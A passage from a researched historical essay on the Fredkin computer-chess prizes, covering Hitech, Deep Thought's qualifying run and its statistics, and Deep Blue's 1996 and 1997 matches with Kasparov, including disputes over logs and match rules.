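The July 1988 figure made Hitech the first computer senior master. Berliner had calculated it himself and the USCF had yet to verify it, but he wrote in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* that his earlier calculations had never been off by more than two points. Hitech's progress had slowed since 1986, partly because the team spent about a year rebuilding the pattern recognisers and partly because opponents had started to prepare for it.

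The new rating followed the Pennsylvania State Championship, where Hitech scored 4½ from five games and beat an international master, Ed Formanek, in the last round. Its performance rating was 2507, which implies an average opponent rating of 2187 by the straight-line formula. The standard error over five such games is about 170 points, so a machine of Hitech's strength could achieve a performance rating above 2500 in a single good weekend. That is a good reason for requiring 25 games.

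Berliner also broke down Hitech's 48 American rated games since August 1987:

| Opponents | Hitech's score |
|---|---|
| Below 2200 | 15–0 |
| 2200 to 2399 | 14½–6½ |
| 2400 to 2499 | 3–1 |
| Top 50 in the United States | 1–7 |

Hitech's performance rating over all 48 games was 2440. Against the top 50, it scored one point from eight games, which corresponds to a performance 338 points below its opponents' average rating. Berliner explained that players above 2500 could still look further ahead than Hitech. He may be right, but eight games is a small sample. If there were no draws, a player rated 120 points below these opponents would score one point or less about a fifth of the time.

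### Denker and Larsen

Two machines are sometimes credited with the first computer win over a grandmaster, because they did it in different settings two months apart.

Hitech played Arnold Denker, a former US champion, at the New School for Social Research in New York from 22 to 25 September 1988. Shelby Lyman, who had presented world championship matches on public television, organised the match because strong programs had trouble finding titled opponents. Hitech won 3½–½. Berliner writes in *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match* that Denker played cautiously and drew the first game, then blundered in the second after reaching a drawn position and again in the third. In the fourth, Hitech sacrificed a bishop on move 10 and won in 23 moves.

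The Standard-Examiner's *Hitech doesn't throw any tantrums on chess plays* (1988) reported the next day that no computer had ever beaten an international grandmaster. Berliner also called it the first such win, but acknowledged that Denker was playing less actively than at his peak. Denker's USCF rating was 2410, almost the same as Hitech's and 90 points below the mark for the intermediate prize. Grandmasters keep the title for life, so beating one does not always mean beating a player of grandmaster strength. The score was still impressive, because if two equal players draw a quarter of their games, each has only about a 7% chance of scoring 3½ or more from four.

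Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen in a tournament held in Long Beach, California, from 24 to 27 November. Larsen, once a contender for the world title, still had a FIDE rating of 2560, which Hsu converts to 2630 to 2660 on the USCF scale. Hsu claimed only that Larsen was the first grandmaster to lose to a computer "in a regular tournament". The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989) used a similar qualification, and the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* list the computer wins over both players, against Denker in a match and against Larsen in a tournament game.

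Hitech was the first computer to beat a holder of the grandmaster title, and Deep Thought was the first to beat one in a tournament. Deep Thought's opponent, Larsen, was a much stronger player than Hitech's. In January 1988, Kasparov had answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. The chess columnist Raymond Keene had not expected it either. Keene (1988), in *Henceforward*, thought that Larsen became impatient on move 27, when he should have made a quiet king move, and challenged the machine to a contest of calculation, which he lost.

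Neither win decided the prize. The Denker games were a match, and the Larsen game counted as one result among 25.

### Deep Thought

In June 1985, Hsu, a graduate student in chip design, concluded that Belle's circuits for generating moves could fit on a single chip. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that his chip could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips. He and Thomas Anantharaman, another student, combined it with a simple chess program and decided to enter the 1986 North American computer championship, then only seven weeks away. They recruited Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk, and the team built its first machine, ChipTest, from parts worth no more than about $1,000. ChipTest scored 50% at the 1986 championship and won every game at the 1987 championship.

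Part of the improvement came from a method called singular extensions. An ordinary search stops at a fixed depth, even in the middle of a forced sequence. ChipTest searched deeper along any line where one side had only one good reply. When a bishop is trapped, for example, its owner has fewer and fewer useful moves, and the extra search can follow the line until the bishop is lost. In one game, this let the machine announce a forced mate within 19 moves.

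Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung, provided about $5,000 for the next machine, Deep Thought. It had two processors on one circuit board and, from August 1988, examined about 750,000 positions a second. This was six times Hitech's speed, enough to search one half-move deeper. At Thompson's rate, the extra half-move would add about 200 rating points, but the actual difference between the two machines' ratings was about 140.

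Deep Thought's first event against humans was the Fredkin Masters Open in May 1988, where it tied for second. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu remembered its performance rating at the event as 2551. The same number appears elsewhere as Deep Thought's USCF rating after Long Beach, so he may have mixed up the two.

At the U.S. Open in August, Deep Thought scored 8½ from 12 games and tied for 18th place with a group that included Denker. Hardware and software bugs hurt its results. One bug made it give up a draw by repetition against the grandmaster Lev Alburt, and it lost the game. But it beat Igor Ivanov, an international master who, according to Berliner, was generally considered as strong as an average grandmaster.

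The Software Toolworks Championship at Long Beach settled the prize. The Los Angeles Times' *1,500 to Play for $130,000 in Chess Tourney* (1988) reported about 1,500 entrants in eight divisions, among them Larsen and the former world champion Mikhail Tal. *Deep Thought (Computer)* lists six wins for the machine, a draw with Vincent McCambridge and a loss to the grandmaster Walter Browne. With 6½ points from eight games, Deep Thought tied for first with the grandmaster Tony Miles. Machines could not win prize money, so Miles took the $10,000 first prize.

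### How strong was a performance of 2660?

Hsu gave Deep Thought's performance rating at Long Beach as 2745. From the result and this rating, one can work back to the strength of the opposition. Six wins and one loss are a margin of five over eight games, so the straight-line formula gives

Rc = 2745 − 400 × 5/8 = 2495

The logarithmic formula gives an average opponent rating of 2490, the level of a strong senior master rather than a grandmaster. Larsen and Browne were the only two grandmasters Deep Thought met. The standard error for those eight games is about 140 points, so 2745 on its own is a very rough estimate.

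The figure for the prize was about 2660 over 25 games. If the run included all eight games at Long Beach, the straight-line formula also shows how Deep Thought did in the other 17:

(25 × 2660 − 8 × 2745) / 17 = 2620

Long Beach therefore raised the average by only about 40 points. Deep Thought performed well above 2500 in the rest of the run.

Hsu's message did not give the score over the 25 games. If Deep Thought scored about 75%, the standard error of its performance rating was about 70 points if a fifth of the games were drawn and 80 if none were. A standard error of 75 gives a 95% range of roughly 2510 to 2810. A machine with a true strength of 2500 would perform at 2660 or better in only about one in 60 sets of 25 games.

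But the 25 games were not a fixed set. Deep Thought had played 42 rated games by mid-December, which contain 18 runs of 25 consecutive games, from games 1 to 25 through games 18 to 42. A team that can choose the best of 18 runs will usually find one that overstates its machine's strength.

The size of the effect follows from how the runs overlap. Moving along by one game drops one old result and adds one new one. If the standard deviation of a single result is σ, each move changes the total by a random amount with a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The 17 moves from the first run to the last therefore form a random walk. If the changes are roughly normal, the expected height of the walk's highest point above its start is

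(√2 × σ / √(2π)) × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√17) ≈ 3.9σ

The total over 25 games has a standard deviation of √25 × σ, or 5σ, so the best run overstates a machine's strength by an average of 3.9/5, or 0.78, standard errors. With a standard error of 75 points, that is almost 60 points.

| Event | In one given run of 25 | In the best run from 42 games |
|---|---|---|
| A machine of strength 2450 performs above 2500 | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 2 |
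| A machine of strength 2500 performs at 2660 or better | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 15 |

The rule was a fairly lenient test of whether a program was really 2500 strength. A program 50 points below that level had about an even chance of passing within 42 games. Deep Thought passed by a much larger margin, and its rating would still be about 2600 after subtracting the full 60 points.

The real bias was probably smaller. Hitech played six games at the Fredkin Masters Open, and if Deep Thought did the same, that event and the U.S. Open account for 18 of its 42 games. If those were its first 18, only 24 came later. The qualifying run would then have been the last round of the U.S. Open and every game since, so it was hardly hand-picked. It would also have begun at about the time the machine reached full speed. This is consistent with Hsu and colleagues' 1990 statement that its performance since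 August 1988 had been above 2600.

Deep Thought also kept playing after it qualified, whereas Belle had largely stopped. Its USCF rating was 2551 in October 1989, according to Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989), and 2552 by the summer of 1990. Ratings change slowly, and these still partly reflected its earlier, buggier games. Its true strength was probably between 2550 and 2620 on the USCF scale, comfortably above the qualifying mark.

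### Grandmaster or international master

Accounts differ on what the intermediate prize was for. Time described it as an award for the first computer to achieve a "grand-master rating", and *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) called it a prize for grandmaster-level performance. In the Chessprogramming wiki, one account connected with the 1997 ceremony for the final prize says that Deep Thought was the first system to play at grandmaster level, while another says that the intermediate prize was for reaching international master status.

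The difference between the two rating scales explains most of the confusion. Hsu estimated that USCF ratings ran 70 to 100 points above FIDE ratings. Berliner (1990), in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, used about the same gap when he converted a FIDE performance of 2592 to roughly 2690. His agreement carries some weight because he was quarrelling with Hsu at the time.

| | USCF scale | Approximate FIDE equivalent |
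|---|---|---|
| Prize condition | 2500 | 2400 to 2430 |
| Deep Thought's 25-game run | 2660 | 2560 to 2590 |
| Deep Thought at Long Beach | 2745 | 2645 to 2675 |

The prize condition was slightly easier than the 2450 performance that FIDE required of a human international master, but close enough that "international master" is a fair description of the threshold. Deep Thought far exceeded it and came within 40 points of the 2600 performance required of a grandmaster, a difference smaller than one standard error. Calling the machine a grandmaster is therefore fair, if slightly generous.

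Hsu and colleagues said that a rating of 2552 put Deep Thought in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. Converted to the FIDE scale, that rating is between 2452 and 2482, just above the 2450 that FIDE required of a new grandmaster. Sports Illustrated did not make this conversion when it compared Deep Thought's 2551 with Kasparov's FIDE rating of 2795. On the FIDE scale, the gap was more than 300 points rather than 244.

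Deep Thought could not have earned a title, because FIDE did not rate computers and a title required both norms and a FIDE rating. No program could therefore have won a prize that depended on the title itself. Any FIDE rating quoted for a program of this period is unofficial, either converted from another rating or calculated from the opponents' ratings.

Some strong players were unconvinced by the numbers. After beating Deep Thought twice in October 1989, Kasparov predicted that it would approach grandmaster level in two or three years. The columnist in The Spectator thought even that was optimistic. But two losses to Kasparov are weak evidence that Deep Thought was below grandmaster level, because an ordinary grandmaster would probably have lost both games too.

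A better objection is that Deep Thought had played only three games against grandmasters when it qualified, and had lost two of them. It had done much better against international masters, with five wins and two draws. By the summer of 1990, it had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in 14 against international masters. If those totals include the games from 1988, it scored four points from seven against grandmasters after it qualified, and six from seven against international masters. The sample is small, but these results and its rating both suggest that it played at the lower end of grandmaster strength.

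### Who agreed to play

Berliner reported in 1988 that about a third of players used their right to refuse a computer opponent, but nobody recorded who turned Belle down.

For Deep Thought, the effect would have had to be very large to change the outcome. If a third of its potential opponents refused to play it, and its 2660 reflects only the other two thirds, its average against everyone would fall to 2500 only if it performed at about 2180 against those who refused, 480 points lower. A gap that large is hard to believe, and the refusals may instead have lowered its rating, as may have happened with Belle.

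Surprise probably helped Deep Thought more. Hsu called it "a sneak attack on the chess world", since the only well-known machine before it was Hitech. Ivanov, who had beaten Hitech easily, read a magazine during the early part of his game with Deep Thought at the U.S. Open. He had put the magazine down by move 19, and he resigned on move 29. Opponents who had studied the machine might have done better.

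Deep Thought's later rating suggests that this advantage was modest. By 1990 the machine was famous and its games had been published, yet its rating had hardly changed. But the team had improved its evaluation of positions in the meantime, which may have offset some rating points lost to better-prepared opponents.

Human opponents were becoming harder to find. By May 1990, according to Berliner, all but three or four of the important American tournaments were closed to computers. A program at that time would have struggled to play enough games to satisfy the 25-game rule.

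### Berliner's two roles

Berliner had a clear conflict of interest, because he administered a prize that his own machine might have won and did not get on well with the leader of the team that won it. This does not by itself show that the conflict affected anything.

The trouble between Hsu and Berliner began in 1985. Hsu recalled in the oral history that Berliner's group had asked him to help design new hardware for Hitech, and that he ended up telling Berliner that 64 chips were the wrong approach and one would be enough. He said Berliner accused him of wasting his time, and Kung warned him that he had upset someone in the department and had better write up his idea.

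The Hitech and Deep Thought teams kept working in the same department, and relations were not all bad. Berliner invited the Deep Thought team to a party at his home. Campbell worked on both machines and added singular extensions to Hitech. The two groups also played many private test games. Berliner asked the students not to reveal the results, and in 2005 Hsu still refused to give them.

In May 1990, Berliner and Hsu argued openly on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The immediate cause was the trophy for the 1989 North American computer championship, where Hitech and Deep Thought had shared first place. The two men disagreed over whether the players had adopted a tie-break rule. Berliner accused Hsu of "re-writing history" and of going through his chess files without permission. Hsu replied that his team had asked before copying anything. Neither man mentioned the intermediate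 prize, though this would have been a natural time for Hsu to bring it up if he had thought that Berliner had obstructed the award.

Berliner could do little to obstruct the award, because the games were public, the USCF certified the results, and the performance rating was calculated by formula. He could have influenced it more by choosing the terms, but a threshold designed to favor Hitech would more naturally have been 2400, the senior master mark that it crossed in July 1988.

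Hitech may even have come close to qualifying. Its performance rating over 48 games was 2440, and those games contain 24 runs of 25 consecutive games. The same random-walk calculation gives an estimate of roughly 2505 for the best run, about 65 points (0.93 standard errors) above the overall figure. The actual figure could have been higher or lower, depending on the order of Hitech's results. Berliner nevertheless announced that Hitech was a senior master and made no claim to the prize.

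Berliner also wrote up the rival machine's success in *AI Magazine*, saying that Deep Thought had "astounded everyone" by beating Ivanov. An administrator without a machine in the contest would have been better, but there is no sign that Berliner delayed the award or bent the rules.

### 1988 or 1989

Deep Thought completed its qualifying games at Long Beach on 27 November 1988. Hsu announced the claim on 17 December, before the USCF had certified the results. The journal of the International Computer Chess Association published the notice *Deep Thought Receives the Fredkin Intermediate Prize* in its first issue of 1989, and Berliner's report appeared that June.

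Accounts from the 1997 ceremony date the award to 1989. Hsu's 1999 article dates it to 1988, as does the caption to the Computer History Museum's photograph *Deep Thought team with Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1988), which shows the five team members after they had won. The caption could be correct if certification took less than two weeks. More likely, Deep Thought qualified in 1988 and the team received the $10,000 early in 1989.

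## Kasparov, Deep Blue and the final prize, 1989 to 1997

Deep Blue won the final prize in May 1997 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989 and an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. He disputed how IBM, which built Deep Blue, had run the 1997 match. Six games are a small sample for deciding which of two players is stronger.

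### What the prize required

The 1980 terms required a program to beat the world champion "in official competition". Berliner published the formal rules in the International Computer Chess Association's journal in 1991, but the text is not openly available and the main accounts of the award do not quote it. It is therefore uncertain what the rules said about the length of the match, the time limits and the opponent.

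Descriptions of the award differ on what it was for. In *Deep Blue*, their technical paper on the machine, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) wrote that they had received the prize for defeating the champion "in a regulation match". AAAI's *Program & Exhibit Guide* (1997) for the conference that hosted the ceremony mentioned only a machine "that beat the world chess champion". Some news reports were wrong. GameSpot's *Deep Blue Team Wins, Again* gave the condition as the first win over a grandmaster, which Hitech and Deep Thought had both managed in 1988.

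The events of 1996 are better evidence of what the prize required than any of these phrases. That February, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov at normal tournament time limits but lost the match, and Carnegie Mellon paid nothing. The university must have taken "beat the world champion" to mean winning a match, which settled the most important ambiguity in the 1980 wording.

"Regulation match" also excludes rapid games. The phrase does not set a minimum number of games or name the body that must approve the match. If Berliner's rules did either, the people who wrote about the award did not mention it.

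### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

The first attempt came in October 1989, before the formal rules, when Kasparov played two games against Deep Thought at a fast time limit and won both easily (Schaeffer and Plaat, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, 1997). Deep Thought was more than 300 points below Kasparov on the FIDE scale. A player 300 points behind has an expected score of 0.15 per game, so the chance of winning two in a row is only about one in 44. If Deep Thought had won both games, Carnegie Mellon would have had to decide whether two fast games were official competition. Berliner's rules appeared less than two years later, and this match may have been one reason for them.

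Kasparov did not expect to lose to a later machine either. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) quotes him as saying after the 1989 match that a computer able to beat the world champion could also "write the best plays", which he called impossible.

Hsu, Campbell and Anantharaman moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990. Joe Hoane, a programmer, replaced Anantharaman at the end of 1990. Their first machine there, Deep Thought 2, used the same chip as Deep Thought but started with 24 processors instead of the usual two. It won the computer championships of 1991 and 1994 and beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993. Among other gaps, its hardware could not detect when the two sides had bishops on squares of opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely, so the team added a software patch that slowed the machine down.

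Deep Blue used a new chip that could run a short search and evaluate positions as well as generate moves. The first chips arrived in September 1995 and had several faults. The corrected version came in January 1996, a month before the match with Kasparov.

### Philadelphia, 1996

IBM posted a summary of the match conditions on its website under the title *Rules*. The players had two hours each for their first 40 moves, another hour for the next 20 and 30 minutes for the rest of the game. They would play all six games whatever the score, and 3–3 would count as a drawn match. The winner would take 80% of a $500,000 purse.

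The machine had 216 chips and examined between 50 and 100 million positions a second, roughly a hundred times as many as Deep Thought. But it had never played under tournament conditions. A version with 24 chips had played two games against each of three grandmasters, beating Ilya Gurevich, drawing with Patrick Wolff and losing both games to Joel Benjamin. Campbell and colleagues joke that Benjamin's wins helped persuade them to hire him as a consultant.

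Kasparov lost the first game, becoming the first reigning champion to lose to a computer at tournament time limits. He then studied how the program played. He won one of the next three games and drew the other two, leaving the score at 2–2, and then won the last two. Most observers concluded that he had figured out how the machine played and would have won by more if the match had continued.

Deep Blue scored two points out of six, which corresponds to a playing strength 120 rating points below Kasparov's. With two games drawn, the standard error is also about 120 points. Kasparov won the match decisively, but the score gives only a rough estimate of the difference in strength, and a machine only slightly weaker than him could easily have lost by the same score.

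### The second machine

For the rematch, IBM built another version of the chip, which could recognise more than 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. Several of the new features addressed mistakes Deep Blue had made in Philadelphia or in test games against Benjamin, who worked on the project full-time from August 1996. The Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas and several New York grandmasters also tested the machine. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher whose backgammon program played about as well as the best humans, helped tune the evaluation.

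Schaeffer and Plaat described Deep Blue as having 512 chips and examining 200 million positions a second, but the team's own paper gives 480 chips and an average of 126 million positions a second during the match, in searches longer than a minute. A speed of 200 million was typical only in quiet positions. Each chip could examine at least two million positions a second, so 480 chips could in principle have examined about a billion, but much of that capacity was lost because it is hard to keep so many processors busy on one search. In three minutes the machine searched every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves and followed forcing lines much further.

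Extra speed probably accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, a pair of commentaries by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata estimated that each extra half-move of depth multiplied Deep Blue's work by only four or five. Doubling the speed would then add just under half a half-move, worth less than 100 points even at Thompson's rate. Simon and Munakata thought better chess knowledge explained most of the difference. This fits the team's account that they considered the search good enough after 1996 and spent nearly all their time on the evaluation.

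Few people expected this to be enough. Kasparov had just scored 8½ from 11 at a very strong tournament in Linares, Spain, and his rating was 2820, his highest yet. Most experts predicted that he would score at least four points out of six, including the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who commentated on the match and expected an easy win.

### New York, 1997

The match took place from 3 to 11 May on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office building, while up to 500 people watched on screens in an auditorium below. The purse was $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser, the same amount Kasparov had received for winning the year before.

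| Game | White | Result | Deep Blue's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 0 |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 1 |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | 1½ |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | 2 |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | 2½ |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 3½ |

Kasparov won the first game the way he had planned. He played quietly, gave up a rook for a minor piece and a pawn, and reached an endgame where Deep Blue had more material but its pieces had no useful moves. None of his pieces crossed the middle of the board during the game. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn after the queens came off.

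#### Game 2

In the second game Kasparov chose a closed position, in which pawns block most of the lines. Programs of the time usually played such positions badly, because closed positions depend more on slow plans than on calculation. Deep Blue played this one very well, gaining space and keeping Kasparov's pieces on their first two ranks for most of the game.

White's 37th move shocked Kasparov. Deep Blue could have won material by moving its queen to b6, as he expected a computer to do, but it moved a bishop to e4 and prevented his counterplay. He resigned eight moves later.

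People following the game on the Internet then found that Kasparov could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape. His assistants waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he thought for five minutes and agreed that he had missed the draw. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn position.

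Schaeffer and Plaat, who both worked on game-playing programs, thought that the fuss over the missed draw distracted from how well Deep Blue had played. That is fair as a comment on the quality of the game, but the prize depended on the score. If Kasparov had claimed the draw and the other five results had been the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

The game also affected the later ones. Two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote in *Time* that the game had "left a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating as he normally did.

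#### Games 3 to 5

Kasparov had good chances in all three draws. In game 3 he built a dominating position, then gave up a pawn for an attack that achieved little. In game 4 he reached an endgame that most experts thought he would win, but he was short of time and missed at least one winning line. Many of the grandmasters present also expected him to win game 5, which followed two rest days, but Deep Blue let his pawn advance and attacked his king with its remaining pieces until it had perpetual check.

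#### Game 6

Kasparov had Black in the last game and chose the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he rarely played. On his seventh move he pushed a pawn to h6 instead of first developing a bishop to d6, as was usual. This order allows White to sacrifice a knight on e6 for a very strong attack, and Deep Blue did so at once. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves and less than an hour of play.

Schaeffer and Plaat believe that Kasparov mixed up two moves, and describe a look of horror on his face when he realised it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* mentions another explanation, that he expected the knight to retreat to e4 because he assumed that Deep Blue's stored library of openings did not cover his move. A program calculating for itself might well not have given up a knight for an attack with no immediate gain. The gamble would fit his strategy of steering the machine into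 unfamiliar openings, but it would have been a very large risk in the deciding game, so a slip seems somewhat more likely.

On either explanation, the game is poor evidence about playing strength. Chess theorists already considered Kasparov's position bad after seven moves, and many human grandmasters would have beaten him from there. The refutation was already well known to human players, so Peterson (1997) gave Deep Blue too much credit in the magazine article *Silicon Champions of the Game* by writing that Kasparov fell into a trap set by the machine.

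### The award in Providence

Carnegie Mellon presented the final prize on 29 July 1997, eleven weeks after the match, at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Providence, Rhode Island. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane split the $100,000. The Computer History Museum's photograph *Deep Blue Team receiving Fredkin prize* (1997) shows all three at the presentation. Peterson described the recipients as the team led by Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the project, but Tan did not receive a share of the money.

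EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* reports that IBM put the $700,000 winner's share of the match purse into its research budget, so only the Fredkin money went to the builders personally. The Fredkin Prize is unlikely to have been much of an incentive for IBM, which estimated that the match had brought it $500 million in free publicity.

AAAI's programme shows that the ceremony was also meant to honour earlier work. Carnegie Mellon awarded medals named after Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, to the Deep Blue team and to the builders of five older programs:

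| Program | Medallists |
|---|---|
| MacHack VI | Richard Greenblatt |
| CHESS 4.7 | David Slate, Larry Atkin |
| Belle | Ken Thompson, Joe Condon |
| Hitech | Hans Berliner, Carl Ebeling, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell |
| Deep Thought | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell, Thomas Anantharaman, Andreas Nowatzyk, Mike Browne |

MacHack was a 1960s MIT program. Campbell appears twice in the list and was also on the Deep Blue team. After the medal presentation, one member of each team joined a panel on what their programs had contributed and whether anything was left to do in computer chess.

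Kasparov declined to attend. The winners told reporters that the worldwide argument about man and machine had surprised them. "It's important to remember that a computer is a tool," Hsu said in the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

### Was Kasparov the champion, and was the match official?

By 1997 there were two world champions. Kasparov had broken away from FIDE in 1993 and set up a rival championship, according to a brief history of chess in Dr. Dobb's. FIDE took away his title, and Anatoly Karpov became its champion. Anyone who recognized only FIDE's title could therefore argue that Deep Blue had not beaten the world champion.

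This objection bears directly on the terms of the prize, but it is weak. Kasparov had won the title from Karpov in 1985, had not lost a championship match since, and was the highest-rated player in the world. A prize for beating the best human player would have made little sense if it had excluded him in favour of a weaker one. Berliner's rules were two years old when the title split, so they probably did not provide for it, and Carnegie Mellon had to use its judgement.

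The match is harder to describe as "official competition", because FIDE did not organise it and no title was at stake. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, supervised the games and appointed the arbiter. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that IBM had bought the right to play Kasparov, which a human challenger would have had to earn by beating other grandmasters in qualifying matches.

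Read strictly, the 1980 phrase might have excluded an exhibition match arranged by a sponsor, but under that reading probably no program could ever have won. The phrase "regulation match" fits much better, because the games used normal time limits and the match had an arbiter, written rules and an appeals board. The team's wording suggests that Berliner's 1991 text used similar language. If it did, the award was well within the terms.

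The length of the match is open to the same kind of doubt, since world championship matches had often lasted up to 24 games. However, no known version of the prize's terms set a minimum, and Kasparov had twice agreed to a six-game match. The short length matters a great deal for judging relative strength, but there is no sign that it affected Deep Blue's eligibility.

### Did Deep Blue have human help?

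Kasparov's most serious charge was that a person might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. If that were true, a computer would not have beaten the champion, and the team would have had no claim to the prize.

Kasparov raised the possibility in front of the audience after game 3. He said that only the best players in the world could have found the bishop move to e4 in game 2, and he could not see how the same program could then have allowed an "easy" draw a few moves later.

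Schaeffer and Plaat argue that search depth explains both the bishop move and the missed perpetual check. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, five times its usual allowance. It first rated the queen move higher, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return for the material he lost, and the queen move's score fell. The bishop move kept the advantage without allowing him that play. The search was deep enough to find all of this, but the perpetual check was a few half-moves too deep. Kasparov also missed the draw, so it can't have been very easy to find.

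Campbell and colleagues later ran a smaller version of Deep Blue on the same position to test how deeply the machine searched. They estimated that the longest lines went between 29 and 39 half-moves deep. The test confirms that the position contained forcing lines of the kind the program searched most deeply. This makes the choice of move much less mysterious, though it does not prove that the machine chose it on the day.

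If, as Kasparov argued, only the best players in the world could find the move, Benjamin and Illescas were unlikely to have supplied it. Both were strong grandmasters, but neither was close to Kasparov's level. For his suspicion to be right, a helper must have understood the position better than they did and still overlooked the draw.

#### The log files

The obvious way to test the charge was to check Deep Blue's log files, which recorded the moves and variations it had considered. Kasparov asked for them during the match and IBM refused. Benjamin later explained that nobody would expect a human player to reveal his analysis to an opponent halfway through a match.

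This is a good reason for not showing the logs to Kasparov, but it does not explain why IBM could not have deposited them with a neutral official after each game. The 1996 rules set a partial precedent by requiring Deep Blue's operator to give the arbiter "a computer printout of the game" within an hour, though that could have meant only a list of moves. A copy of the 1997 rules that Yergin (2005) posted to a computer chess forum, in *Re: A Blast from the past*, has no such clause. When Kasparov played another program in 2003, the organisers required the log files to go to the arbiter after every game, according to ChessBase's *Man vs Computer*.

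Accounts differ on when Kasparov received the logs. Hoekenga writes that IBM gave them to him the day after the match, and that Kasparov complained that they listed the lines the machine had considered without showing why it chose one. In his *Time* article, dated 26 May, Kasparov said he still did not have the "complete" printouts. Both accounts can be true if IBM first gave him the logs for only some games or moves.

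Complete logs would not have ended the argument, because someone who believed that IBM had interfered with the moves could also believe that it had edited the logs. Giving Deep Blue the same position again to see if it repeated its move would not have settled the matter either. The team's paper explains that the search was non-deterministic because small differences in timing changed how the processors divided the work, so the machine could behave differently in the same position.

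The 1997 rules gave some control to an outside body, the ACM's appeals board, which was to monitor the playing hall and the facilities that both sides used, and to act on any irregularity. The board was not fully independent, because IBM was both sponsor and opponent and, as Schaeffer and Plaat put it, paid everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They did not doubt the officials' honesty, and they noted that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

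It is very unlikely that a person chose Deep Blue's moves. No evidence of human interference has emerged, and the move that prompted the accusation has a good technical explanation. IBM could easily have strengthened this case by giving the logs to the arbiter.

#### Changes to the program

Under Rule 13 of the 1997 match, IBM's staff could openly replace "any or all" of the machine's hardware and software at any time during play, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn to move and any work in the playing hall was absolutely necessary. Yergin calls this rule "quite revealing", but the 1996 rules contained almost the same sentence, and Kasparov won that match.

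IBM's programmers and grandmasters adjusted Deep Blue between games, which may help explain why it played so much better in the second game than in the first. Human players make similar adjustments. Kasparov had his own team, which included the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian, and he changed his openings in response to what he saw.

This objection matters little for the prize. Neither of the smaller prizes required a frozen program, and Deep Thought's builders fixed bugs and improved its hardware during the months it was playing qualifying games. The objection does affect what the match measured, because Kasparov played six games against a machine that had a team of engineers and chess players behind it and was not exactly the same in each game.

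### Kasparov's other complaints

Several more objections concern the fairness of the match. They affect how well the result shows who was stronger, but not the terms of the prize.

#### Nothing to study

Kasparov normally prepared for an opponent by studying that player's past games, but Deep Blue had almost none. The full 1996 machine had played only its six games against him, and the 1997 machine had played no tournament games. IBM's smaller version, Deep Blue Jr., had won short matches against the grandmasters Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde, both by 1½–½, and had given many exhibitions around the country. But the exhibitions could not show how the new machine would play at full strength with a slow time limit.

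IBM had all of Kasparov's published games and a year to prepare. The 1996 match suggests how large this advantage might have been. Kasparov lost the first game to an unfamiliar machine and did much better once he had seen how it played. By the 1997 match, IBM had rebuilt the evaluation function, so part of what he had learned was out of date. For his 2003 match, the organisers gave him the program six months in advance.

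Lack of information was not Kasparov's only problem. He knew that IBM had hired grandmasters and designed a new chip, yet he based his preparation on how commercial programs played. He avoided sharp positions and chose openings he hardly ever used. Schaeffer and Plaat noticed that both his losses came in openings Karpov favoured. Seirawan thought Kasparov was "poorly prepared" and did not understand the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov wrote that the standard strategy against computers had worked perfectly in game 1 and never again.

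He also complained of a hostile atmosphere and a venue designed to suit the machine. "I accepted the conditions," he added. These things may well have hurt his play, since people, unlike computers, play worse when they are upset. But coping with pressure is part of winning a chess match, and the terms of the prize do not appear to require the champion to be at his best.

#### No rematch

Immediately after losing, Kasparov challenged IBM to another match that autumn. He wanted ten games over 20 days, the logs of ten earlier Deep Blue games against a neutral opponent, and an organiser other than IBM. The winner would take the whole purse. IBM declined and retired the machine.

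The refusal could not affect the prize, which was for the first machine to beat the champion. A loss in the autumn would not have undone the win in May. Deep Thought had not been required to defend its performance rating either.

The 1997 match probably overstates Deep Blue's strength, though, as Belle's final rating overstated Belle's, because IBM's team played Kasparov again after losing in 1996 and stopped after winning in 1997. A machine with a 21% chance of winning each match has a 38% chance of winning at least one of two. This is only an illustration, since the two versions of Deep Blue were not equally strong, but it shows why a third match would have been more informative than another analysis of the second.

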